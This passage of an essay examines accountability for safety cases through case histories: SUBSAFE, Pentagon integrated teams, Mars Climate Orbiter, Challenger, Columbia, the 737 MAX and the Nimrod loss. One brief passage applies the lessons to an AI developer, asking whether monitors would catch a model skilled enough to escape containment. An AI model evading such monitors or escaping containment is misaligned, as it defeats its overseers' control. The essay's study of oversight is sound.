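Three people, besides the certifying official, can therefore block certification. The programme manager must explain the joint claim in person, in front of two people who know enough to contradict him and don't work for him. This arrangement comes close to combining an accountable owner with independent review. Its drawback is delay, because a mistaken objection from any one office holds up a safe submarine.

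Sullivan spoke of holding people accountable at all levels but described no penalties. In 2022, a federal judge imposed one, sentencing Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, to 30 months in prison for falsifying tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The records showed who had reported the results, but the falsification had gone on for about three decades. Many auditors can therefore miss false paperwork that looks like objective evidence.

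Even so, SUBSAFE's record is impressive. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost sixteen submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. In the forty years before Sullivan testified it lost one, *Scorpion*, in 1968, which was not certified.

Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines: *Cochino* after a battery fire, *Stickleback* in a collision, and *Thresher*. At that rate, it would have lost about seven in those forty years. The old rate implies about thirteen, but using it overstates the improvement because accidents had already become rarer. Luck is unlikely to explain why the Navy lost one submarine instead of seven, but designs, training and budgets changed along with the safety rules, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to SUBSAFE.

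It is even harder to credit the division into three offices for the Navy's loss record. The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, and the Navy lost no certified submarine in the 22 years before that change or in the years after it, so we cannot tell from losses whether independence helped. The audits are better evidence. Reviews at around the time of the change found that years of success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The new office's audits then found discrepancies in safety-critical parts that past success had made easy to ignore.

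A near-disaster in 2005 is more informative about the technical requirements of SUBSAFE, which is meant to ensure that submarines can recover from flooding. The submarine *San Francisco* ran into an undersea mountain at high speed, which killed one sailor and tore open the bow, but the crew surfaced and sailed home.

### One team with the authority to decide

In May 1995, the US Secretary of Defense told weapons programmes to use integrated product teams as widely as possible. These teams bring together people from design, manufacturing, testing and finance, and have the authority to develop and deliver the product. Companies had adopted the idea in the 1980s because specialists working in sequence kept discovering each other's mistakes too late. For example, a manufacturing department might find that the engine didn't fit in its compartment and send the car back to the designers.

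*DOD Teaming Practices Not Achieving Potential Results* (2001), a study of eight projects by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives some persuasive examples. At Caterpillar, designers proposed an enormous gear for a vehicle, and most of their team saw no problem. A production engineer pointed out that no manufacturer made gears that large, so the team redesigned it. The team solved this hidden profile because the one person who knew the fact took part in the discussion early enough.

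Engineers on the Marine Corps' Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle doubted that the gun's targeting system needed to stay calibrated for several days. A user representative on the team said gunners recalibrated it daily anyway. The team relaxed the requirement within a week, after consulting one outside organisation. Programme officials estimated that the decision would have taken six months without an integrated team.

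Those six months would mostly have been wasted. But for a safety case, a team's ability to relax its own requirements quickly also carries a risk, because the outsiders it no longer has to consult may include people who would have objected.

GAO also examined twelve teams in four Pentagon programmes that were late, over budget or underperforming. Seven of the teams were not responsible for delivering a product or making day-to-day decisions about it. The other five lacked people from important fields such as testing or cost. One team supposedly had members from both of these fields, but when GAO met them, some had not attended for a long time and others didn't know the team existed.

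The Pentagon called these groups integrated teams but did not give them the power that such teams were supposed to have. Their members could raise a problem but could not decide what to do about it. One team took six months and many consultations to settle a question about excess weight. In one office, 71% of team members had joined after the start, and one member had worked under four programme managers in four years. It might therefore have been hard to find anyone who could explain an early decision.

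GAO conceded that it is hard to prove that weak teams caused the programmes' problems. It had also chosen companies known for excellent teams and, apart from the amphibious vehicle, Pentagon programmes known to be in trouble. This selection built some link between good teams and good results into the comparison.

The amphibious vehicle, GAO's one Pentagon success, went wrong soon afterwards. It had won two awards for managing cost and technology (Congressional Research Service, 2009). But Air Force auditors warned in December 2002 that the programme had no overall system engineer with the authority to make the parts work together, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle* (2008), named after the vehicle's later title. They blamed the vehicle's excessive weight on poor communication between government and contractor staff, a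 problem that sharing a building was supposed to have fixed. A second audit in 2006 found much the same problems.

In tests that year, the vehicle broke down every four and a half hours on average. The Marine Corps still paid the contractor, General Dynamics, more than $60 million in performance bonuses, which rewarded the wrong thing. The Pentagon cancelled the vehicle in 2011.

A rushed schedule also contributed to the failure, and officials complained that Congress had provided too little money. But GAO had judged the teams by how quickly they made decisions and whether they were on schedule, before anyone had thoroughly tested the complete vehicle. A safety-case team that settles every disagreement within a week may look equally good until somebody tests the team's joint claim.

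### The company that must own its safety case

British law places the decision with a company rather than a team. In 1990 Lord Cullen reported on the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. He recommended that each operator submit a safety case to the regulator, but he thought the operator should write it mainly to assure itself that its operations were safe. Regulations followed in 1992. The dutyholder, normally the company that operates the platform, may not run it until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted the safety case, and remains responsible for safety afterwards.

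The regulator can thus say no, and the dutyholder has to explain itself to the regulator. The rule also makes it difficult for the dutyholder to shift responsibility to contractors, who do much of the work offshore. But the law does not necessarily identify anyone inside the company who answers for the top-level claim. Courts can fine a dutyholder without any manager having to defend the argument in the safety case. Pettit's account leaves open this gap between corporate and personal responsibility. British bank regulators later tried to close a similar gap by requiring a named manager for each responsibility.

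Nuclear regulators have gone further in specifying who should understand the safety case. Operators of nuclear sites often pay contractors to write parts of their safety cases. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator, which holds the licence, to be an "intelligent customer" (or "informed customer"), with enough expertise of its own to specify the work, understand the result, challenge it and decide whether to accept it. The regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) add that the people in the organisation who are directly responsible for safety should own the safety case.

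A licensee fails this test if it has to call the contractor whenever an inspector asks why an assumption is reasonable. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod project team failed when it relied on a safety case that a contractor had largely written. Meeting the requirement means paying again for expertise that the licensee has already bought from the contractor, and a company under pressure to cut staff may find its own reviewers the easiest to cut.

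The same test can apply inside a company. In the three-team run, the head of research is in effect a customer of the behaviour, containment and monitoring teams. If he can't explain, without their help, why the monitors would catch a model skilled enough to escape, he can't answer for the joint claim even if he signs for it.

### How far the successes count

Historians study Apollo and Rickover partly because they succeeded. An equally stubborn admiral whose reactors had leaked would have lost his job, and few people would now quote him on responsibility. Nobody has counted how many failed programmes also had one powerful owner. If many did, the successes would be weak evidence that having such an owner helps.

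The famous programmes also had large budgets. Johnson reports that Apollo cost more than $19 billion up to the first landing and employed 300,000 people. Congress tolerated high costs in the space programme but not spectacular failures, so a manager who delayed work to fix an interface was doing what Congress wanted. A manager with Low's authority but a tenth of the money might have approved riskier changes.

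ELDO had an integration group, and auditors noted in 2002 that the amphibious vehicle project had no system engineer. So people in both cases knew that the interfaces were a problem, and nobody with enough authority fixed them. These failures make it more plausible that knowledge without authority is dangerous. But both projects had other weaknesses, and investigators looking back at a failure can nearly always point to a manager the project lacked.

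Stable designs also helped. Apollo Explorer records that in August 1968 Apollo managers agreed that once a spacecraft reached the launch site, they would allow only changes that were needed for safety or mission success or that sped up the final checks. A submarine stays in service for decades, and the Navy controls every repair to its safety-critical parts. Even so, the Navy changed its safety criterion 37 times in the eleven years before it published the SUBSAFE manual in 1974. An AI developer whose models and sandboxes change from one training run to the next can copy the three-way veto immediately, but it will have much less time to learn which requirements the three offices should enforce.

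## Accidents at the boundaries between specialist teams

NASA kept using Apollo's system of readiness reviews and signed certificates, but later lost two shuttles with their crews and a spacecraft at Mars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified generations of very safe airliners before it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, but two MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other. In each case, some specialists knew the decisive fact or had good reason to look for it, and investigators later traced how far the information had been passed on.

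In these accidents, one group knew something that another group did not act on. This can happen in at least three ways. The interface between two teams may have no owner, so nobody has the job of combining what the teams know. It may have an owner whom nobody tells, or one who hears the objection and overrules it. Appointing an owner doesn't help if her staff keep bad news from her, nor does a better reporting channel if she has already heard the news and disagrees.

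### Pounds and newtons

Mars Climate Orbiter was due to enter orbit around Mars on 23 September 1999. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and ran it from Denver, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California calculated its path. From time to time the spacecraft fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels. Each firing pushed it slightly off course, so Lockheed Martin's software produced a file for the navigators recording the size of each push.

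The interface document between Lockheed Martin and JPL required metric units, but the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) found that the file was in pound-seconds instead of newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' program counted less than a quarter of each push. Nobody had tested the software from end to end against the document's requirements. Noel Hinners, a Lockheed Martin vice president, accepted that his company was responsible for delivering metric data and said, "To be very blunt, it was overlooked" (*String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault*, Los Angeles Times).

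Frequent thruster firings made the mistake far worse. The orbiter had a solar panel on only one side, so sunlight kept twisting it and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The uncounted part of the push grew faster by the same factor. Engineers had planned to cancel the twisting by flipping the spacecraft over every day, but they later dropped the flip and didn't tell the navigators.

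The navigators noticed that something was wrong. Formatting errors kept them from using the files for the first four months, but within a week of starting in April 1999 they could see that the files understated the pushes. They couldn't measure the shortfall directly, because their tracking mainly detected motion towards or away from Earth and most of each push was at right angles to that. Through the spring and summer, different methods of calculating the path disagreed, and one consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars. The navigators raised this by e-mail instead of using the laboratory's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, which would have required somebody to resolve the matter before closing it.

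| Stage | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates in the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the orbiter could survive | 80 km |
| Actual altitude, calculated afterwards | 57 km |

A fifth course correction could have raised the path. Staff discussed one shortly before arrival, but nobody had prepared the commands or agreed what would justify using them. It is also unclear whose decision it was. The Board wrote in its second report, *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000), that people hesitated when it asked "Who is the mission manager?" One replied that the flight operations manager acted like a mission manager but didn't have the title. The operations team also had no systems engineer. One navigator and a team leader handled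 the orbiter's navigation while the wider project ran three missions.

The Board called the unit mistake the root cause, which under NASA's definition meant only the first controllable failure in the chain. Both reports focus much more on why nobody caught the mistake in nine months. Edward Weiler, who ran NASA's space science, had taken this view a week after the loss. In the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), he said, "The problem here was not the error," and blamed the systems engineering and the checks that should have detected it. The reasoning is that every spacecraft project makes mistakes, and a project that can't catch this one will probably miss the next. That seems right, although the Board had no count of the mistakes that the same checks had caught.

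The Board recommended a mission manager and a systems engineer for the orbiter's sister craft, Mars Polar Lander, and wanted the people who used ground software to sign off on it. It also wanted every project member to feel accountable for the whole mission. Thompson would see little use in the last recommendation, since a forum can't tell whom to question if everyone answers for everything. The lander disappeared on 3 December 1999, less than a month after the first report. Reviewers thought its software had probably mistaken a jolt from the opening legs for touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Anyone appointed in November could not easily have found this fault, because other people had designed and tested the software long before.

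### What the shuttle's managers didn't hear

One person was accountable for the decision to launch the shuttle *Challenger*. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, could refuse to launch, and he would have to explain himself if he launched wrongly. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, ranked below him. Managers at the Marshall centre in Alabama supervised the booster rockets and reported to Aldrich. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in Utah. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster.

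The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes testimony from Thiokol's engineers, who learned on 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, that the temperature at the launch pad would fall well below freezing overnight. In a teleconference at 8:45 that evening, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues argued that the rubber O-rings would seal the booster joint more slowly in the cold. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

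Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they realised nobody was listening. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided that Thiokol would now recommend launching. Nobody replied when Stanley Reinartz, the head of Marshall's shuttle office, asked over the line whether anyone disagreed.

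Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had recommended telling Aldrich, but Reinartz chose not to. Around 11:30 that night Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from rough seas, but didn't mention the O-rings. Marshall's director heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had settled it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the launch site all said later, when asked, that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections.

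Moore nevertheless had every signature he needed, each from someone vouching for a part of the shuttle. NASA had classed the seal as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and Mulloy had waived a restriction on launching with it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich didn't know about the restriction or the waivers. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of readiness documents for this flight.

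Two different failures happened on the same evening. Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' objections and overruled them, and the NASA official responsible for the launch never learned of the argument. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself.

Boisjoly and Lund both said that they normally had to show the booster was ready, but that night they felt they had to prove it would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified. A safety case rightly places the burden of proof on those claiming that a system is safe, but so did NASA's reviews, and a displeased customer reversed that burden within two hours.

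Boisjoly also testified that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. Under General Putt's rule, a specialist only had to give his view, and Boisjoly had done so. But nobody took the engineers' facts to the person at the top, and the rule doesn't work unless somebody does.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He told them that if the launch went wrong, he wouldn't want to explain it to a board of inquiry. Bovens hopes for this kind of anticipation, and it made McDonald press his case, but he had no veto. The Marshall managers told him it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his views as advice.

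The Commission recommended that NASA establish a safety office whose head would report directly to the administrator, record its readiness reviews, and set a policy on who could waive launch restrictions. Mulloy retired within months, as did Marshall's director. McDonald had tried to stop the launch, but he was one of the first people to face consequences. Thiokol gave him a lesser job after he testified, then put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts.

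### When the rules have absorbed the risk

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the Commission had misunderstood the managers, who broke few rules and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The first damaged O-ring alarmed engineers, but they studied it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and approved the next flight. When the damage came back, it no longer surprised them, and they needed only a little more justification to accept slightly worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, flying with damaged seals was an approved practice with years of analysis behind it.

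Much of the testimony fits her account. Boisjoly's chart summarising his worries also listed the reasons he had accepted for continuing to fly in warmer weather. When Marshall's managers asked him to quantify the risk, he couldn't, and NASA's engineers distrusted arguments without numbers. Neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's believed the erosion was critical. The booster office had even stopped counting the erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich no anomaly reports, and nobody had to hide anything from him.

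The Rogers Commission described a similar progression, in which NASA and its contractor failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. William Rogers complained during the hearings that the launch process served to "eliminate the elements of judgment and good sense", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The main disagreement is over how much blame the people who followed the process still bear.

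Vaughan's theory explains very well why the managers saw no emergency, but less well why Reinartz kept a two-hour argument with the manufacturer from Aldrich, whom he reported to. Lovingood worked at Marshall under the same rules and with the same history, yet he thought Aldrich should hear about the dispute.

If she is right, though, telling Moore might not have saved the crew, because he would have heard the engineers' doubts together with years of approved reasons for discounting them. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched had he known, but he said so after seven people had died. An owner who relies on the same accepted standards as her staff can be fully informed and still make the same mistake they do.

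### The request for pictures

The *Columbia* accident came closest to testing Vaughan's theory. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a teaching case from NASA (2011). Foam had come off the same spot on a flight three months earlier. After that flight, managers decided for the first time not to classify that kind of loss as an in-flight anomaly, and accepted an argument that it didn't threaten the next flight.

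Engineers who studied the launch film couldn't tell how badly the foam had damaged Columbia's wing, and wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose account Spaceflight Now reproduced, counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The requests came from different people by different routes. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, sent his through the engineering department rather than the managers running the mission.

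Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that somebody wanted pictures and asked who had a formal requirement for them. She didn't ask Rocha's team, and nobody she did ask could name a requirement, so she had the inquiries to the military stopped. Rocha's engineers then learned that they had to show the pictures were necessary, which was hard because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Like Boisjoly and Lund, they had to prove there was a danger before anyone would act on it.

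On 1 February *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, and its seven crew members died. Furniss reported that Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, told Congress it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The Board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

Ham was also responsible for preparing the next shuttle launch, which had no spare days left in its schedule. The Board's report concludes that most of her questions about the foam concerned that launch. She called the earlier argument for flying with foam loss "lousy", although she had attended the meeting that accepted it. Someone in her position could take responsibility for safety only by risking a delay to a launch she was also responsible for.

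The Board's main organisational remedy was to separate technical authority from responsibility for cost and schedule. It had expected to find a strong safety organisation, but wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any quantitative or qualitative support. The programme they were meant to check provided much of their funding. The Board wanted an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would set the technical requirements, have the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The Navy's submarine programme, which the Board had studied, already kept its technical authority separate from its programme managers.

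The power to decide what counts as an anomaly matters because Mulloy's office had kept O-ring damage out of the reports by no longer calling it an anomaly. Vaughan worked on the Board's report, and this part of the proposal addresses the drift she described. An authority can also drift if the same engineers approve waivers for twenty years, but they would not be under pressure to meet a launch date.

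NASA adopted the idea and then altered it. It set up an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to make independent assessments. In 2005 the chief engineer began appointing individual engineers to hold authority over particular technical fields. The following year a new administrator, Michael Griffin, gave most of this authority to the engineering heads at NASA's centres. They stayed outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, but authority was less concentrated than the Board had proposed. BTW Media reports that an outside group judged NASA to have met 12 of the Board's 15 conditions for flying again. *Discovery* shed another large piece of foam when it flew in July 2005.

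At the June 2006 readiness review for the next shuttle flight, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because of the foam. Griffin overruled them, arguing that NASA might lose the shuttle to foam damage but not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. The two men kept their dissent on the record and didn't appeal, and the shuttle returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin right, since *Challenger* had also flown safely with a bad seal. But he heard the objection directly, replied to its substance in public, and made clear that the decision was his. The arrangement allowed him to overrule the specialists, whereas any of the three offices that certify a submarine could have stopped the process.

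Gehman told senators that NASA's managers had ["missed signals"](), but the Board promised its witnesses confidentiality and avoided blaming individuals. NASA moved Ham and several other shuttle managers to different jobs.

### One piece of software in several files

Specialists at Boeing had years to assess the 737 MAX's MCAS software, but it changed while they were assessing it. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different place, and that Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with those earlier aircraft. When the nose rose too steeply, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

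Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare manoeuvre at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. The maximum movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and it could activate repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed both features among the safety issues that Boeing had to fix. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

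The FAA asked NASA and regulators from nine other authorities to examine how it had approved the system. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft. That rule requires a manufacturer to assess what it has changed and the areas the change affects, but not to analyse every interaction across the aircraft. The documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. They described it in pieces across many papers, so a specialist could check her own paper without seeing how the stronger software, the single sensor and the pilots' reactions fitted together.

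Pilots' reactions were critical because Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push from MCAS within seconds and correct it. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an e-mail whether a single sensor failure could set MCAS off. Mark Forkner, the pilot who dealt with the FAA's training specialists, had persuaded them to leave MCAS out of the manuals. That omission was easier to defend for the original, weaker version than for the stronger one, because Boeing was now relying on pilots to respond quickly to a system they had never heard of.

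Michael Teal, the aircraft's chief project engineer, approved the stronger version, but he told the committee that he hadn't known it depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. So the MAX had something like an accountable owner, but nobody had properly informed him. Thompson would still ask whether Teal's ignorance was negligent. Teal didn't need to know every line of the software, but he could have asked what would happen if its input was wrong.

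The FAA knew even less about MCAS. A review panel found that its staff weren't aware enough of the system to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The FAA's review also wasn't very independent, because it relied on Boeing's staff and documents. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that some Boeing employees who held approval powers on the agency's behalf faced "undue pressures" from the company.

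The two inquiries differ over how far the gaps were deliberate. Christopher Hart, who chaired the international review, asked whether poor communication contributed to the failure to think through the stronger MCAS. The House committee accused Boeing of concealing information. Both explanations could be true of different people, but they call for different remedies. Better documents help people who want to share what they know, while getting information from people who don't requires penalties or inspections.

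The international reviewers recommended that manufacturers and regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft and its pilots and mechanics. They also warned that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, since no rulebook covers every interaction. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had lost his job in December 2019 but left with around $62 million in pay and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner, who was far removed from the decision to make MCAS stronger. They said he had learned about the change in late 2016 and kept it from the FAA. His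 lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about it, and a jury acquitted him within hours. This is close to the outcome Pettit feared, in which a company pays for a disaster but its members' individual shares of responsibility are hard to establish.

### Telling the failures apart

To explain cases like these, investigators need to establish whether anyone had the job of judging the joint claim and, if so, what that person had heard.

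| Failure | Clearest case | What could have helped | What would have done little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owned the interface | Mars Climate Orbiter | A systems engineer with authority over both teams | Urging the navigators to notice more |
| The owner was not told | NASA's leaders before *Challenger* | A direct route from the engineers to Moore | Another signature on the certificates |
| The owner heard and overruled | Thiokol's managers | A veto for someone who didn't depend on the customer | A fuller presentation by Boisjoly |

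*Columbia* doesn't fit neatly into one row, because a gap between teams often leaves the owner above them uninformed. Nobody owned the requests for pictures, but the mission had an owner, and Ham had heard a version of the request without the reasons for it. At Boeing, nobody had covered the whole of MCAS in one assessment, so Teal had little chance of reading about it.

Low regularly overruled specialists on Apollo, and doing so isn't a failure in itself. The Thiokol decision was flawed because the managers had almost no new evidence about cold seals, the customer had just shown its displeasure, and the people at NASA who would act on the new recommendation couldn't hear the engineers object.

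Vaughan's explanation doesn't fit any of the rows, because even when an interface has an owner who hears every fact and agrees with her specialists, the standard they all share can be wrong. That problem calls for a reviewer who hasn't spent years getting used to the standard.

### Why accidents can't show how often teams succeed

Thiokol's engineers had trouble on the night of the teleconference partly because both sides compared only flights with damaged seals. One of the worst cases had flown at 53°F, but another seal had been damaged at 75°F, so temperature seemed hardly to matter. When investigators later included the undamaged flights, they found that all three launches below 61°F had damaged O-rings, compared with 4 of the 21 warmer ones.

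Accident inquiries examine safety judgements that ended in disaster, but calculating a failure rate also requires counting the judgements that turned out well. In an invented example, divided teams make 1,000 safety judgements and 10 end in disaster, while integrated teams make 100 and 2 end in disaster. Investigators would find a divided team behind ten of the twelve disasters and might well recommend integrating teams everywhere, even though the integrated teams failed at twice the rate, 2% against 1%.

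The successes missing from accident reports can be very numerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airliners were having about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and that American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. A process with that record deserves some credit, even though it let MCAS through. Gehman made a similar point in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. He held up his inch-thick report on *Columbia* and said that a report on all the good things NASA did would be thicker.

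A bad judgement often does no harm, so counting safe outcomes isn't enough either. *Challenger*'s last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th, and several of the 24 successful launches before it had damaged seals. Measuring how well a team judges would require examining the judgements themselves, including those that were harmless only by luck.

Mulloy testified in his own defence that his office dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore. It had to, because managers who heard about every problem would soon stop listening to any of them. Nobody knows how many of those problems the office settled correctly, or how often a contractor's engineers had objected and lost before a flight that landed safely. The silence before *Challenger* was a striking warning sign if that happened before one launch in fifty, but it explains much less about the disaster if that was ordinary practice,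 happening before every other launch.

An organisation could check whether its safety-case teams diffuse responsibility by picking past approvals at random, regardless of outcome, and tracing each recorded doubt to the person who settled it. Each sample would take a few people some weeks. The check would work only for doubts that were formally recorded, and the Mars Climate Orbiter navigators left theirs in e-mails.

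## The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod maritime reconnaissance aircraft, whereas NASA and Boeing relied on readiness reviews and certification files. On paper, the Nimrod case had most of the features people recommend for accountability. An integrated team commissioned it, the team had a named leader, and an outside company acted as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006, about eighteen months after the team finished the case, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

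An RAF board of inquiry worked out the probable physical cause of the aircraft's loss. The Defence Secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine how the safety case had come about and who was responsible. The UK government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

Eleven minutes after XV230 finished refuelling in mid-air, the crew had warnings of fire and smoke, and their last radio message came five minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The fire was in a compartment that they couldn't reach and that had no extinguishing system. Haddon-Cave thought the fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air.

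Designers had created this danger in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, British Aerospace added a second one for a cooling system in about 1979, and in about 1989 British Aerospace installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. This equipment could let fuel reach the area heated by the ducts. The danger came from combining the work of teams twenty years apart, and a safety case for the whole aircraft was a good opportunity to find it.

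### How three organisations made the case

Work on the Nimrod safety case began in April 2001, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team commissioned and accepted BAE's work, and carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

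BAE's engineers had to list the aircraft's hazards, assess each one and say how to control it. The report's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that the engineers left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The two groups overlapped, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards still needed work. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air ducts, was in both groups.

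At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the customer signed off the case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

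BAE had hidden the gaps at the meeting, but anyone who read its reports carefully could have seen that H73 was open. The project team didn't read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. QinetiQ had also sent somebody to the critical meeting without briefing him properly, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions there.

Inside the project team, the work had moved down the hierarchy. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* summarises the findings on each person. Group Captain George Baber led the team. Wing Commander Michael Eagles was supposed to manage production of the safety case, but he delegated it "wholesale" to Frank Walsh, a civilian safety manager who had too little experience and little supervision. Walsh assessed hazards himself in a manner Haddon-Cave called "slapdash". When he realised he had overlooked important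 matters, he didn't tell his superiors.

In the third phase, the team had to decide how serious the outstanding hazards were. As this phase was beginning, in November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The rupture contradicted any claim that the ducts were safe, but the ministry treated it as a one-off. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that nobody considered what it meant for the safety case. The team later rated hazard H73 "tolerable", meaning that the aircraft could keep flying with it.

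The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss in Scotland had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. They could have described how the aircraft behaved after thirty years of use, including where it leaked. BAE relied heavily on old design documents, which described the aircraft as its makers had intended it.

Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. On that assumption, the safety case was just paperwork, and it hardly mattered who read it.

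### Whom each party could point to

Each organisation could explain its part by referring to another.

| Organisation | Its job | Its main failure | A possible excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Left H73 unassessed and concealed how much was unfinished | The customer had the reports and accepted them |
| Project team | Check the work, accept it and settle the remaining hazards | Didn't read the reports properly and rated H73 tolerable | The manufacturer knew the aircraft, and an independent adviser had signed |
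| QinetiQ | Give independent advice | Signed without reading the reports | Nobody had properly appointed it to audit the safety case |

The same was true of individuals. Baber relied on Eagles to manage the work, Eagles relied on Walsh, and Walsh could fairly complain that nobody should have given him the job. Chris Lowe, BAE's chief airworthiness engineer, told the inquiry he had kept only a "top level" eye on the project. The head of the ministry's logistics organisation, who was above Baber, had set a target in 2000 of cutting costs by 20% in five years, and his successor inherited it.

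This looks like the problem of many hands, and the theory predicts rather well how the work was done. Two companies and a government team all behaved as though somebody else had checked, as the second inspectors in the laboratory sometimes did. Besides this shared weakness, their errors had a common source, because BAE had misled the other two. A third or fourth signature obtained at the same meeting would therefore have added very little assurance.

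The theory also predicts that nobody can be held responsible afterwards, and there Haddon-Cave disagreed.

### Ten names

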